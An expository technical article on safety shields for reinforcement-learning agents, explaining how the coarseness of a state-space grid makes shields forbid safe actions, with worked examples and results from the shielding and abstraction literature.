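# Abstraction granularity and the permissiveness of safety shields

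## What a shield is and what it means for one to be permissive

A shield is a filter that stops a reinforcement-learning agent from taking actions that could lead to a safety violation. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Training shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards whatever earns the most reward over time. The usual mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Nothing in the loop prevents dangerous actions, especially early in training, when the agent has to try actions to learn what they do. A shield works from outside the loop, specifying for each state which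 actions the agent may take without risking a violation, now or at any later step.

Shields come from work on reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents. Because real state spaces are often huge or infinite, engineers usually compute a shield on a finite abstract model in which each element represents many real states. The shield has to treat all the states in one element alike. If the elements are large, a shield can be safe and still forbid many harmless actions, sometimes all of them.

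Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. After each switch, the valve must hold its position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent opens and closes the valve and learns to save heating energy, which depends on the level in a way that isn't known beforehand. A state consists of the level, the valve's position and the time left before the valve may switch again. The safety property φ is the set of states with a level strictly between 0 and 100 litres. A run of the system is safe if it never leaves φ.

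The shield has to step in before the system reaches a state where no action can guarantee that it stays in φ. For example, with 98 litres in the tank and a valve that must remain open for one more second, no water has spilled yet, but it may within a second and no action can prevent it.

### Filtering before or after the choice

In pre-shielding, the agent receives the list of allowed actions before it picks one, and it learns under that restriction from the first step. In post-shielding, the agent picks freely, and the shield substitutes an allowed action if the agent's choice is not allowed. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while post-shielding works with any algorithm but, if implemented carelessly, makes it unclear which action earned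 a reward.

Papers differ on whether post-shielding can happen during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for correcting an agent that was trained without a shield. The post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can also run during training, in which case the designer has to decide whether to penalize the overruled action or give it the reward earned by the action that replaced it.

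It matters a good deal whether the shield is present during training. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another closely without hitting it, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 11,371 for an agent shielded only after training and 6,912 for one trained under the shield. Their explanation is that an agent trained without the shield can settle on a strategy that the shield later overrules. Overruling an agent's choices does not seem to be harmful in itself. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) applied the correction during training on pendulum and quadrotor tasks, and replacing unsafe actions did better on average than restricting the agent's choice beforehand.

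Either kind of shield can be converted into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choices a post-shield leaves unchanged form a pre-shield's list of allowed choices, and that adding a substitution rule to a pre-shield makes it a post-shield. Permissiveness can therefore be studied through the sets of allowed choices for both kinds of shield.

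### Computing a shield on cells

For systems with continuous states, Brorholt and colleagues compute the allowed sets as follows.

1. Divide the state space into finitely many cells. The size of the cells is the granularity: coarse means few large cells, fine means many small ones.
2. For each cell C and action a, record every cell C′ that the system can enter from C. The rule is generous: C leads to C′ under a, written C →ₐ C′, if some state in C can reach some state in C′ in one step.
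3. Keep the cells that lie wholly inside φ and discard the rest. Call the kept cells W₀.
4. Delete every cell that has no action whose outcomes all lie in cells still kept.
5. Repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

The survivors are the controllable cells, W. From each of them some action always leads to another controllable cell, so the agent can keep up safety forever. W is the largest set of cells that satisfies

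W = W₀ ∩ { C : for some action a, every C′ with C →ₐ C′ belongs to W }

The word "largest" is needed because the equation can have several solutions, including the empty set if every action has at least one successor. Enlarging W on the right-hand side never removes anything from the set on the left, so a largest solution exists by Tarski's fixed-point theorem. With finitely many cells, the deletions reach it in finitely many rounds.

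Computer scientists treat the same procedure as a safety game between two players. The agent chooses an action, an opponent picks one of the cells the action may lead to, and the agent loses if play ever leaves the safe cells. W is then the agent's winning region.

Suppose the tank's abstraction has one cell per litre, with a separate copy for each status of the valve. Cell 98 covers levels from 98 up to 99. If the valve is open and must stay open for one more second, the level may reach 100, so the first round deletes this copy of cell 98. The second round deletes the copy of cell 96 with two seconds to hold, since it may lead to the copy just deleted. In cell 94, with the valve closed and free to switch, opening the valve may lead to the deleted copy of cell 96, but keeping it closed cannot lead to a deleted cell. This copy of cell 94 therefore remains, with keeping the valve closed as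 its only allowed action. The resulting limit agrees with the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues report for the tank, which forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

Once W is known, the shield follows directly:

ν(C) = { a : every C′ with C →ₐ C′ belongs to W }

The shield ν is the most permissive shield on the cells. Suppose another rule also keeps the cell model safe forever. The cells in which it can operate are wholly safe, and each has an action that stays among them. W is the largest set of cells with these properties, so it contains them all. Every action the other rule permits therefore leads only into W, so ν permits it too. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves a version of this result that also covers rules whose permissions depend on the whole history of the run. The notion of permissiveness goes back to *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002),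 which studies strategies that include the behaviours of many others.

A shield on cells is useful only if it also protects the real system. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if ν is safe on the cell model, then the rule that gives each real state the actions ν allows in its cell is safe for the real system. Shields with this property are called sound. Suppose a real state s is in a controllable cell and an allowed action moves the system to s′. By the generous rule in step 2, this one real step is enough to record a transition from the cell of s to the cell of s′. Since ν allowed the action, the cell of s′ is controllable and therefore inside φ. The same argument applies to every later step, so the system stays inside φ.

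The proof holds only if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every real outcome and possibly some that cannot happen. For many systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, no algorithm can compute the transitions exactly. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record where the runs end. Simulation can miss outcomes, in which case the proof no longer applies. On a model of a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in the air, with cells 0.02 wide, a shield built from two points per dimension allowed an unsafe run in testing. With four or more points per dimension, a million test episodes produced no unsafe runs, which is strong statistical evidence of safety but weaker than a proof.

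### Most permissive relative to what

The maximality proof compares ν with other rules on the same cells, and does not establish what would be safe in the real system. The phrase "minimal interference", which Alshiekh and colleagues use for the same property, is limited in the same way. They prove that their shield interferes least among those that enforce safety in every MDP the abstract model fits. To justify blocking an action, they construct an MDP that agrees with the model and with everything observed so far, and in which the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation, but the agent may be in a different MDP.

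Suppose users in one building always draw at least half a litre per second from the tank. The level can then rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless. The shield still blocks it because the model allows for a draw of zero, so even the best shield for the model is too strict for this building. Merging states into larger cells has a similar effect, because the shield must guard against every outcome possible from any state in the cell, whichever state the system is actually in.

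According to Krasowski and colleagues, the actions a method can verify as safe are a subset of the safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. A sound check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Permissiveness in the full sense is the size of the verified set relative to the safe set. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists never hindering safe actions as a trait of shields, which is therefore true only if "safe" means safe in the model. The theorems in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) make the same distinction, since soundness carries over from the abstract model to the real system, while optimality needs an extra condition on how the model merges states.

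A shield's permissiveness depends on how the model treats leaving the grid, as well as on cell size. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents two shields for the bouncing ball, one that counts leaving the grid as safe and one that counts it as unsafe. The second forbids hitting the ball when it is moving too fast, a restriction that comes from where the grid ends. Comparisons between granularities have to hold such choices fixed.

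Even relative to a model, a most permissive safe shield exists only when safety is absolute. If violations are allowed up to some probability, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive. In their counterexample, a fork sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and each side has a risky action that ends in a violation. If the permitted risk is one half, a policy may take the risky action on one side but not on both. A shield that observes the agent on the left cannot determine what the agent would have done on the right.

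### How to measure permissiveness

The cleanest way to compare the permissiveness of two shields is by inclusion. Heck and colleagues count a policy as allowed if the shield leaves it unchanged, and rank one shield above another if it allows every policy the other allows and at least one more. Many pairs of shields can't be ranked this way, since each may allow a policy the other forbids. Experiments therefore report numerical measures of permissiveness, though each of the common ones misses something.

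The most direct measure of permissiveness is the share of state-action pairs that the shield allows. When cells differ in size, the count has to weight them by volume, or a region with many small cells will dominate it. Ideally the denominator would contain only the truly safe pairs, but finding those means solving the exact problem that the abstraction was meant to avoid, so in practice it often contains all pairs. The share also gives the same weight to states the agent needs and states it never visits. In the tank, the shield removes one action from a handful of nearly full cells, which barely changes the share, but those cells matter most if heating is cheapest near the top.

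One remedy is to measure permissiveness only in the states a particular agent visits. Heck and colleagues report the ratio of allowed actions over an agent's first 50 steps. On a model of a delivery drone, the same classical shield scored 0.160 with an agent that ignored safety, 0.987 with one trained to be careful, and 0.762 with one that acted at random. The ratio therefore depends on the agent as well as the shield. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead scores a strategy by the average number or weight of the transitions it blocks. Weights let the analyst treat some blocked transitions as worse than others, but the analyst has to justify them.

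The size of the controllable set measures how much of the state space the agent may enter, but not how many actions it can choose from there. For example, cell 94 of the tank counts as fully controllable even though the agent can take only one action in it.

One basic check on a shield is whether the start state lies in the controllable set. If it doesn't, the shield offers no guarantee from where the agent begins, even if most other cells are controllable. In the extreme case, which coarse grids can produce, no cell is controllable and the shield is empty. If the start state is controllable, we still know little about how much freedom the agent has. When the transitions come from simulation, the start state may also be wrongly classed as controllable, because simulation can miss transitions that could have removed cells from the set.

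Intervention counts record how often a post-shield replaces the agent's action. They have no meaning for an agent trained under a pre-shield, and a cautious agent will trigger few interventions even under a very strict shield. The counts also depend on which substitute action the shield picks. In the cruise-control task, Brorholt and colleagues kept the allowed sets fixed and changed only the substitution rule. Compared with a random substitute, a rule tuned to reduce interventions cut them by 15.3% but raised the cost by 3.7%. A rule tuned to reduce cost lowered it by 5.3% but raised interventions by 29.1%.

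Users ultimately care about the agent's return, its total reward, but the return depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as the shield. Giving the agent more freedom does not always raise the return. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that delivers a package between buildings in a wind. A shield that allowed no risk forced a long detour and lowered the final reward. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% left the passage between the buildings open, and agents using them learned faster and earned more reward than an agent with no shield.

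## How a coarse grid removes safe actions, worked through in numbers

A robot stands on a strip eight units long, with a drop at each end. Its position is a number in [0, 8). At every step it must move exactly one unit left or right. The safety property φ is that the robot stays on the strip, and the robot's task is to get from 0.5 to 6 or beyond. The example can be solved exactly, so we can count the safe actions that each grid removes.

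With two actions at each position, there are 16 units of state-action pairs. Moving left is unsafe from [0, 1), and moving right is unsafe from [7, 8). Every other move keeps the robot on the strip, where it always has at least one safe move, so it can go on forever. Therefore, 14 of the 16 units (87.5%) are safe, and no sound shield can permit more.

### The shield at four cell widths

With cells of width 1, each move carries one cell exactly onto an adjacent cell. The shield blocks only left in [0, 1) and right in [7, 8), so it permits the full 87.5%.

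At width 2, the cell [0, 2) contains both 0.5, where a move left ends in the drop, and 1.5, where the same move is harmless. The shield has to treat the two positions alike, so it blocks left moves throughout the cell. For the same reason, it blocks right moves throughout [6, 8). It still allows 12 units, or 75%. The robot can move right everywhere below 6, and it gets from 0.5 to 6.5 in six steps, as quickly as it would without a shield.

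Width 4 gives two cells. The shield blocks left throughout [0, 4) because moving left is unsafe below 1, and blocks right throughout [4, 8) because moving right is unsafe from 7 upwards. This leaves one action at every position, so the shield permits 50% of all pairs. Starting at 0.5, the robot has to move right until it reaches 4.5, then alternate between 3.5 and 4.5 forever, so it never reaches 6.

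At width 8 the whole strip is one cell. Moving left is unsafe from some positions in the cell and moving right is unsafe from others, so no action is safe from every position. The synthesis deletes the cell, which leaves the shield empty.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Pairs permitted, out of 16 | Share | Robot starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 87.5% | reaches 6.5 in six steps |
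| 2 | 4 | 12 | 75% | reaches 6.5 in six steps |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 50% | shuttles between 3.5 and 4.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0% | has no permitted action |

For these four widths w, the share of permitted pairs is 1 − w/8, so it falls steadily as the cells grow. But going from width 1 to width 2 makes the task no harder, while going from width 2 to width 4 makes the goal unreachable. The width at which the goal becomes unreachable depends on where the goal is, although the share of permitted pairs does not. If the robot only had to reach 4, the width-4 shield would let it get there in four steps. If it had to reach 7, the width-2 shield would already be too strict, because it blocks the move from 6.5 to 7.5.

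### Three ways to lose safe actions

In every loss so far, the shield has ruled out an action for a whole cell because the action has a bad outcome from at least one state in that cell. Two other mechanisms can also remove safe actions, but they don't appear here because the ends of the strip coincide with cell edges. They appear if the right-hand drop moves in by half a unit, so that the strip is [0, 7.5).

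The shorter strip has 15 units of position-action pairs. Moving left is unsafe from [0, 1) and moving right is unsafe from [6.5, 7.5), which leaves 13 safe units. The robot can still walk from 0.5 to 6.5 in six steps and then turn back.

On the width-1 grid, the last cell, [7, 8), is now half floor and half drop. The synthesis keeps only cells that lie wholly inside φ, so it discards this one. That removes half a unit of safe actions, since the robot could have moved left from [7, 7.5). The shield also blocks moving right throughout [6, 7), because that move ends in the discarded cell. This removes another half unit, since moving right from [6, 6.5) is safe. The shield permits 12 of the 13 safe units.

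The same half unit restricts the robot far more on coarser grids. At width 2, the cell that overhangs the drop is [6, 8), which contains every goal position. The shield permits 8 of the 13 safe units and keeps the robot below 6, so it cannot reach the goal. On the full strip, the robot could finish its task in six steps with this grid.

At width 4, the overhanging cell is [4, 8). Once the synthesis discards it, the cell [0, 4) has no usable action, because moving left may end in the drop and moving right may enter the discarded cell. The next round deletes [0, 4), leaving no cells. This grid permitted half of all pairs on the full strip but permits none on the shorter one, even though the robot could walk back and forth there safely forever.

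In this last collapse, loss spreads from cell to cell through the fixpoint. *Privacy Preserving Controller Synthesis via Belief Abstraction* (2018) describes the same chain of deletions in a different problem, where the states are an observer's possible beliefs about a system. The paper suggests that if the chain deletes the initial state, the partition may be too coarse, and it recommends a finer one. This advice doesn't cover the width-4 grid on the full strip, where the initial state survives but the robot still cannot do its task.

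In two dimensions, cut cells are almost unavoidable, because obstacles rarely have straight edges that follow the grid. Suppose cells are one unit wide and a round obstacle has a radius just under 1. If the obstacle is centred where four cells meet, it touches all four, and the synthesis discards an area of 4 to avoid a disc of area about 3.1. If it is centred in the middle of a cell, it touches nine cells, and the discarded area is 9.

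*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such cuts continue until no controllable cells remain, even though many states are safe. The system is a harmonic oscillator whose state moves in a circle around the origin. The state space is a square four units wide, divided into 16 cells of width 1, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the centre. The only action lets the motion continue for 1.2 time units. Every state outside the disc is safe because it circles the obstacle without getting any closer to it.

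Suppose the disc fits inside the four central cells. The synthesis discards those four at the start. Each of the eight cells along their sides contains a state that the motion carries into the central cells, such as one just to their right, so the first round deletes all eight. Each of the four corner cells leads to one of those eight, so the synthesis deletes the corners by the second round. In reality, a state in a corner is far from the obstacle and would keep circling at that distance.

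### Paths that no real state can follow

Some of this loss comes from spurious transitions, which are sequences of steps between cells that the abstract model allows but no real state can follow. A sequence can be impossible even when each of its steps is possible on its own. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) use the term only for single steps and call the longer sequences spurious trajectories.

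In the width-4 model of the full strip, a robot in [0, 4) can reach the drop in two moves. It can move right into [4, 8), as a robot at 3.5 does, and then right off the strip, as a robot at 7.5 does. No real robot can make both moves in a row, because two moves from a position below 4 end below 6. When the shuttling robot has just come from the left half, it is somewhere in [4, 5) and could safely move right three more times. The model records only that it is in [4, 8), so the shield turns it back.

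This uncertainty grows with the number of steps. On the width-2 grid, a robot that starts in [0, 2) and moves right three times ends up somewhere in [3, 5). In the model, the first move may lead to either of two cells, the second to any of three, and the third to any of four, which is the whole strip. If the model treated the three moves as one move of three units, only [2, 4) and [4, 6) would be possible.

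*Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (Janssens, Banse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a controller that has to avoid an obstacle on the way to a target. When the controller holds an input for two short time steps, the system can end up in any of 12 cells in the model. Three touch the obstacle, so the synthesis rejects the input. When the controller holds the same input for one step twice as long, the system can reach only four cells in the model, none of which touches the obstacle, so the synthesis accepts it. The grid and the motion are the same in both cases, but the short steps do worse because the model discards the system's position within its cell twice instead of once. Longer steps give the controller fewer chances to change course, so the paper's method offers both lengths.

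The cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, shows how quickly these errors can add up. Brorholt and colleagues divided the pole's angle and angular velocity into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and the complete fixpoint iteration deleted all 400. When they stopped it after three rounds, the boundaries between permitted and forbidden actions roughly matched those of a working shield on a 30 by 30 grid. They attribute the loss of every cell in the full run to paths that exist between cells but not between states. Stopping early does not solve the problem, because the resulting shield guarantees safety for only three steps.

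A spurious loop from a cell to itself is harmless for a shield if the cell is safe. At width 2, a robot that moves right from 0.5 lands at 1.5, still in [0, 2), so the model contains such a loop. The model therefore allows the robot to keep moving right forever without leaving the cell, although in reality two moves right always take it out. Because of this, we cannot use the model to prove that the robot eventually reaches 6.

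Peper and colleagues measured the effect of such loops on a model of a steered vehicle that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, using 60 cells in each of three dimensions. They removed a loop only after calculating that every real path leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. Removing loops raised the share of truly safe states they could verify from 19.5% to 40.1% when they bounded each cell's successors with close-fitting polytopes (shapes whose flat sides can lie at any angle), but only from 19.2% to 19.6% when they used boxes aligned to the axes. The task included reaching the target, so these figures overstate what a pure safety shield would gain.

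### When the successors are only bounds

The strip example is unrealistically simple because basic arithmetic gives the exact set of positions after each move. For most systems, the designer has to use an over-approximation, which is usually larger than the true set. If the over-approximation touches a cell that the true set does not, that cell becomes a spurious successor, even though no state in the starting cell can reach it in a single step.

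Suppose the calculation for the strip enlarges every set of successors by 0.25 on both sides. At width 1, a robot that moves right from [6, 7) lands in [7, 8), but the calculation gives 6.75 to 8.25, which extends past the end of the strip. The shield now blocks right in [6, 7) and left in [1, 2), in addition to right in [7, 8) and left in [0, 1). It permits 12 units instead of 14, so its share falls from 87.5% to 75%.

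The grid makes this loss larger than the error alone would. If the robot's moves really were uncertain by 0.25, moving left would be unsafe below 1.25 and moving right would be unsafe from about 6.75, which adds half a unit of unsafe pairs in total. The shield loses two units because it can only block an action in whole cells.

At width 2, the same enlargement changes nothing, and the shield still permits 75%. A move right from [4, 6) gives 4.75 to 7.25, which is still on the strip, and the shield already blocked right in the last cell. The finer grid has lost its whole advantage over the coarser one, because the error in the successors now limits both. Smaller cells help little when the successors are calculated too loosely.

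An experiment with the bouncing ball separates the two sources of loss. Brorholt and colleagues fixed the grid at cells 0.01 wide and used the program JuliaReach to compute guaranteed bounds on the successors. JuliaReach divides each control period of 0.1 time units into shorter steps and bounds the motion over each one. With steps of 0.002, the resulting shield classified the ball's start state as unsafe, but with steps of 0.001 the shield classified it as safe and came with a full guarantee. The ball, the cells and the safety property were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the tighter bounds. The tighter calculation took 41 hours instead of 24.5. On cells 0.02 wide, where sampling had produced a usable shield, JuliaReach could not establish that any safe strategy existed.

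Peper and colleagues compared three ways of computing successors on a model of a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, using a grid of 100 by 100 cells each time. With boxes, a cell had up to 80 possible successors, and they could verify 83.6% of the truly safe states. Polytopes reduced the maximum to 51 successors and raised the verified share to 89.1%, but took about 14 times as long to build as the boxes. With random samples of the real motion, the maximum was 10 and the verified share was 90.0%. The small further gain from sampling may come with errors that this score doesn't measure. Samples can miss a transition, which could let an unsafe state pass as safe, and the score counts only truly safe states that are verified.

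### The wrapping effect

Boxes are popular because a computer can store one as two numbers per dimension and quickly check which cells it touches, but they fit loosely around shapes that rotate. If a square with sides of length 1 rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has sides of length √2 and an area of 2. If the next step rotates that box, instead of the square, by another 45 degrees, the new box has an area of 4. After ten such steps, the box has an area of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the real square still has an area of 1.

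This growth is the wrapping effect. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, defines it as the overestimation from enclosing a set in another set of a simple, fixed shape. If each enclosure is the starting point for the next, the overestimate can grow exponentially even when the true set stays small.

In *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang (2026) works through a classic version by Ramon Moore. A square 0.1 wide makes one full revolution in eight turns of 45 degrees. If a new box encloses the set after each turn, the width grows from 0.1 to 1.6. A turn by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, so smaller turns reduce the growth at each step but increase the total. With 16 turns, one revolution multiplies the width by about 72 instead of 16, and as the turns shrink further, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. Dividing the motion into shorter steps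 can therefore make the bounds worse unless the method also tracks the set's orientation.

Wrapping can occur even when nothing visibly rotates. Revol gives the example of a digital filter that computes each value as 1.8 times the previous one, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input that varies slightly. In ordinary simulation, the output settles near 14. When Revol replaced the numbers with intervals, the output interval was 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ wide after a hundred. In the real filter, successive values are related, so the subtraction cancels much of any deviation. A box treats the two values as independent, so their widths add even though the values are subtracted. Each new width is 1.8 times the last one plus 0.9 times the one before, plus a constant for the input.

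A box can also be much larger than the set it encloses after a single exact step. Zhang describes a system that bends the straight segment from −1 to 1 into an arc of the parabola y = x². The smallest box around the arc has an area of 2, although the arc has no area. Small boxes follow the curve more closely, but more of them are needed. Zhang's program needed 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

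The usual remedy for wrapping is to use shapes that turn with the motion. In Zhang's test on the rotating square, a method that kept the set's orientation between steps needed 85 boxes to cover it at each of nine moments in the revolution, while a direct method needed more and more. Another common choice is the zonotope, a symmetric shape made by adding line segments together. Its segments rotate and stretch exactly under linear motion, but each step adds new ones, so the program must regularly simplify the shape. It can easily do this by replacing surplus segments with a box, but doing so repeatedly brings back the wrapping.

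Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, reduce this growth by estimating, for each surplus segment, whether boxing it or absorbing it into the remaining segments will enlarge the set less at the next step. Their method produced tighter sets in almost all of their comparisons on eleven benchmark scenarios, but ran on average 10% slower than the best fixed method. It did worse where it predicted the next step poorly.

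These methods help a shield only within one control period. At the end of the period, the synthesis replaces the set of successors with every cell that the set touches, and the next step starts from all of those cells in full. Suppose a motion turns a unit cell by 45 degrees around its centre. The turned square touches five cells, the original and its four side neighbours, while the box around it touches nine. After a second turn of 45 degrees, the real square covers its original cell again, but in the model the state may be in any of nine cells with exact one-step successors, or any of 21 with boxes.

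## What theory says about refining the grid

Splitting cells can make a shield more permissive but never less, provided that the finer grid keeps every edge of the coarser one. Such a grid is called a nested refinement. Halving the width of every cell and splitting a single cell both produce nested refinements.

### Why splitting cells never hurts

Let W be the set of controllable cells on the coarse grid. Split the grid, and let P be the set of all pieces of cells in W. Let D be a piece of some cell C in W, and let a be an action that the coarse shield allows in C.

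If D →ₐ D′, then some state in D can reach some state in D′ in one step. The first state also lies in C, and the second lies in the coarse cell C′ that contains D′, so C →ₐ C′. Since the shield allows a in C, C′ belongs to W, and its piece D′ belongs to P. Therefore, the action a can lead from D only to cells in P.

Every piece in P also lies inside φ, because the cell it came from does. So P is a set of wholly safe cells, each with an action that keeps the system in P. The controllable cells of the finer grid are the largest set with these properties, so they include all of P. The finer shield also allows in D every action that the coarse shield allowed in C, so the share of permitted state-action pairs, weighted by volume, cannot fall.

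The proof requires that a piece of a cell can reach only states that the whole cell can reach. This is always true of the exact successors, but when a program computes only bounds on them, the bound for a piece must lie within the bound for the whole cell. The definition of interval bounds in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (Li and Liu, 2016) does not guarantee this. It requires only that a bound contain the true successors and shrink to a point as the cell does, so the bound for a piece could extend outside the bound for the whole cell. A program can enforce the condition by intersecting the two bounds, since the true successors of the piece lie in both.

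Sampled successors can break the condition too. Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for a voltage converter with cells 0.05 wide. With two sample points per dimension, the shield accepted the start state, and testing found no unsafe runs. With three or four points on the same grid, the shield rejected the start state because the samples had found more transitions. Splitting a cell and sampling each piece also adds points, so it can make a shield stricter by finding transitions that the coarse grid's samples missed.

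### Finer grids that move the edges

Smaller cells may make the shield less permissive if the new grid is not a nested refinement of the old one. On the full strip [0, 8), cells of width 4 permit 50% of all pairs, while cells of width 3 permit only 37.5%. The width-3 cells are [0, 3), [3, 6) and [6, 9), and the synthesis discards the last one because it extends past the drop. The shield must then block right moves throughout [3, 6), since some of them end in the discarded cell, and left moves throughout [0, 3). That leaves three units of right moves and three of left moves, or 6 of the 16.

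This result depends on letting cells of equal width extend past the end of the state space, as they may in the grids of Brorholt and colleagues. If the designer shortens the last cell to [6, 8), the shield permits 11 of the 16 units, or 68.75%, which is more than it permits with cells of width 4.

But a finer grid can make the shield less permissive even if it fits the strip exactly. If the strip is divided into nine cells of width 8/9 instead of eight cells of width 1, the second cell runs from about 0.89 to 1.78. It includes a few positions below 1, where moving left is unsafe, so the shield blocks left moves throughout the cell. It likewise blocks right moves throughout the second-to-last cell. The shield permits 14 of the 18 combinations of cell and action, or 77.8%, down from 87.5%. The eight-cell grid did better because it happened to have edges at 1 and 7, exactly where the safe actions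 change.

Experiments meant to isolate the effect of granularity should therefore use cell widths that divide one another. The theorem does not cover the cart-pole comparison between a 20 by 20 and a 30 by 30 grid, because the finer grid lacks some of the coarser grid's edges. With exact successors, a 60 by 60 grid over the same ranges would be at least as permissive as either.

Since any split is a nested refinement, a program can also split only the cells where this seems useful. *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (Bulancea, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) splits cells just outside the controllable set to try to enlarge it. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) uses an optimistic and a pessimistic model, and splits the cells whose status the two models do not determine.

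However, a method that splits only cells outside the controllable set can stop too early. On the full strip with width 4, both cells are controllable, so the method would split nothing, even though the robot cannot reach 6.

### When a fine enough grid finds a shield

Even with monotonicity, an empty shield could stay empty no matter how many times the designer halves the cells. Li and Liu point out that refinement raises the chance of finding a controllable set but doesn't by itself guarantee that a fine enough grid will yield one. They prove that it will for systems in which the agent can stay safe with some margin.

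Suppose K is a set of safe states, and from every state in K some action leads to a point where everything within distance r is also in K. The largest such r is the margin of K, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. With a margin of r, the agent can stay in K forever even if a disturbance shifts the state by up to r after every step.

The theorem also requires K to be closed and bounded. The agent must have finitely many actions, each of which takes a state to a single next state. There must also be a constant L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that any two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart after the same action.

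Suppose a cell of width w contains a state x of K, and some action takes x to a point in K at least r from K's boundary. Every other state in the cell starts within w of x, so the action takes it to within L·w of where x lands. If L·w ≤ r, the whole cell lands in K. The action therefore leads only to cells that contain part of K, and the same reasoning applies to each of those. If all these cells lie inside φ, the synthesis keeps them, because they form a set in which the agent can stay forever. Li and Liu ensure that the cells lie inside φ by starting from a region made up of whole boxes.

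The argument also covers individual actions. If an action takes x to a point at least L·w inside K, the shield allows that action throughout the cell of x. As the cells shrink, the only actions into K that the shield may still block are therefore those that land close to the edge of K.

The strip, with its end points included, has a margin of 1, because a robot at the end can get only one unit away from the drop in one move. Two robots that make the same move stay the same distance apart, so L is also 1. The theorem guarantees a shield for any width up to 1 that fits the strip. Widths 2 and 4 also give a shield, so the condition is far from necessary.

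Li and Liu's algorithm bisects boxes until it can decide their status or their width falls below a chosen precision ε. If L·ε ≤ r, the result contains every set with margin r and lies within the largest set where the agent can stay safe, so an empty result proves that no set with margin r exists. For general nonlinear systems the margin is hard to compute in advance, so Li and Liu suggest starting with a coarse precision and reducing ε until the result is no longer empty. This search ends if some set has a positive margin, but may go on forever if none does.

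Even then, a finite grid usually doesn't recover all of the largest set in which the agent can stay safe. Li and Liu prove that if this set is smaller than the region they started from, it has zero margin. This is because a state on the edge of the set, but in the interior of the starting region, has no action that leads to the set's interior. If it had one, the same action would also take its close neighbours into the set, so they would belong to it and the state would not be on the edge. The guarantee therefore applies only to smaller sets inside the largest one.

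Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, extends the guarantee to continuous ranges of actions and to goals beyond safety, such as reaching a target. Pick two disturbance sizes, δ₁ < δ₂. If a strategy can achieve the goal under disturbances of up to δ₂, then a fine enough finite model yields a strategy that achieves it under disturbances of up to δ₁. The states and actions must come from closed and bounded sets, and the dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant L on them. The model is fine enough if

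δ₁ + L(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂

where η is the width of the cells, μ is the spacing of the actions on their own grid, and ε is the error in the computed successors. Each term after δ₁ is an extra disturbance that the model introduces. Merging nearby states and rounding actions adds L(η + μ), rounding the next state to a cell adds η, and loose bounds add ε. A second condition requires the strategy to keep slightly further away from obstacles, which leaves room for the cells that an obstacle cuts.

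This property is called robust completeness, or approximate completeness in Liu's paper. A complete method finds a strategy whenever one exists, while the methods here find one whenever some strategy would still work under a slightly larger disturbance. If the successor bounds stay 0.25 too loose, as in one version of the strip, ε stays at 0.25 at every cell width, and the theorem covers only systems that can tolerate disturbances larger than that. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) proves a similar result for systems with random transitions.

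### A safe system that no rectangular grid can shield

The harmonic oscillator of Brorholt and colleagues, for which cells of width 1 gave an empty shield, has no margin. Its state turns by 1.2 radians around the obstacle at each step. Finer partitions cannot work either, although Brorholt and colleagues suggest that they could, since safety matters only at discrete points in time.

A full turn is 2π radians, so each step covers 0.6/π of a turn, or about 19%. This fraction is irrational because π is, so a state never returns exactly to an earlier position, and over time it comes arbitrarily close to every point on its circle. After 21 steps, for example, it has made four turns and overshot its starting point by about 0.07 radians, and the next 21 steps shift it by the same amount.

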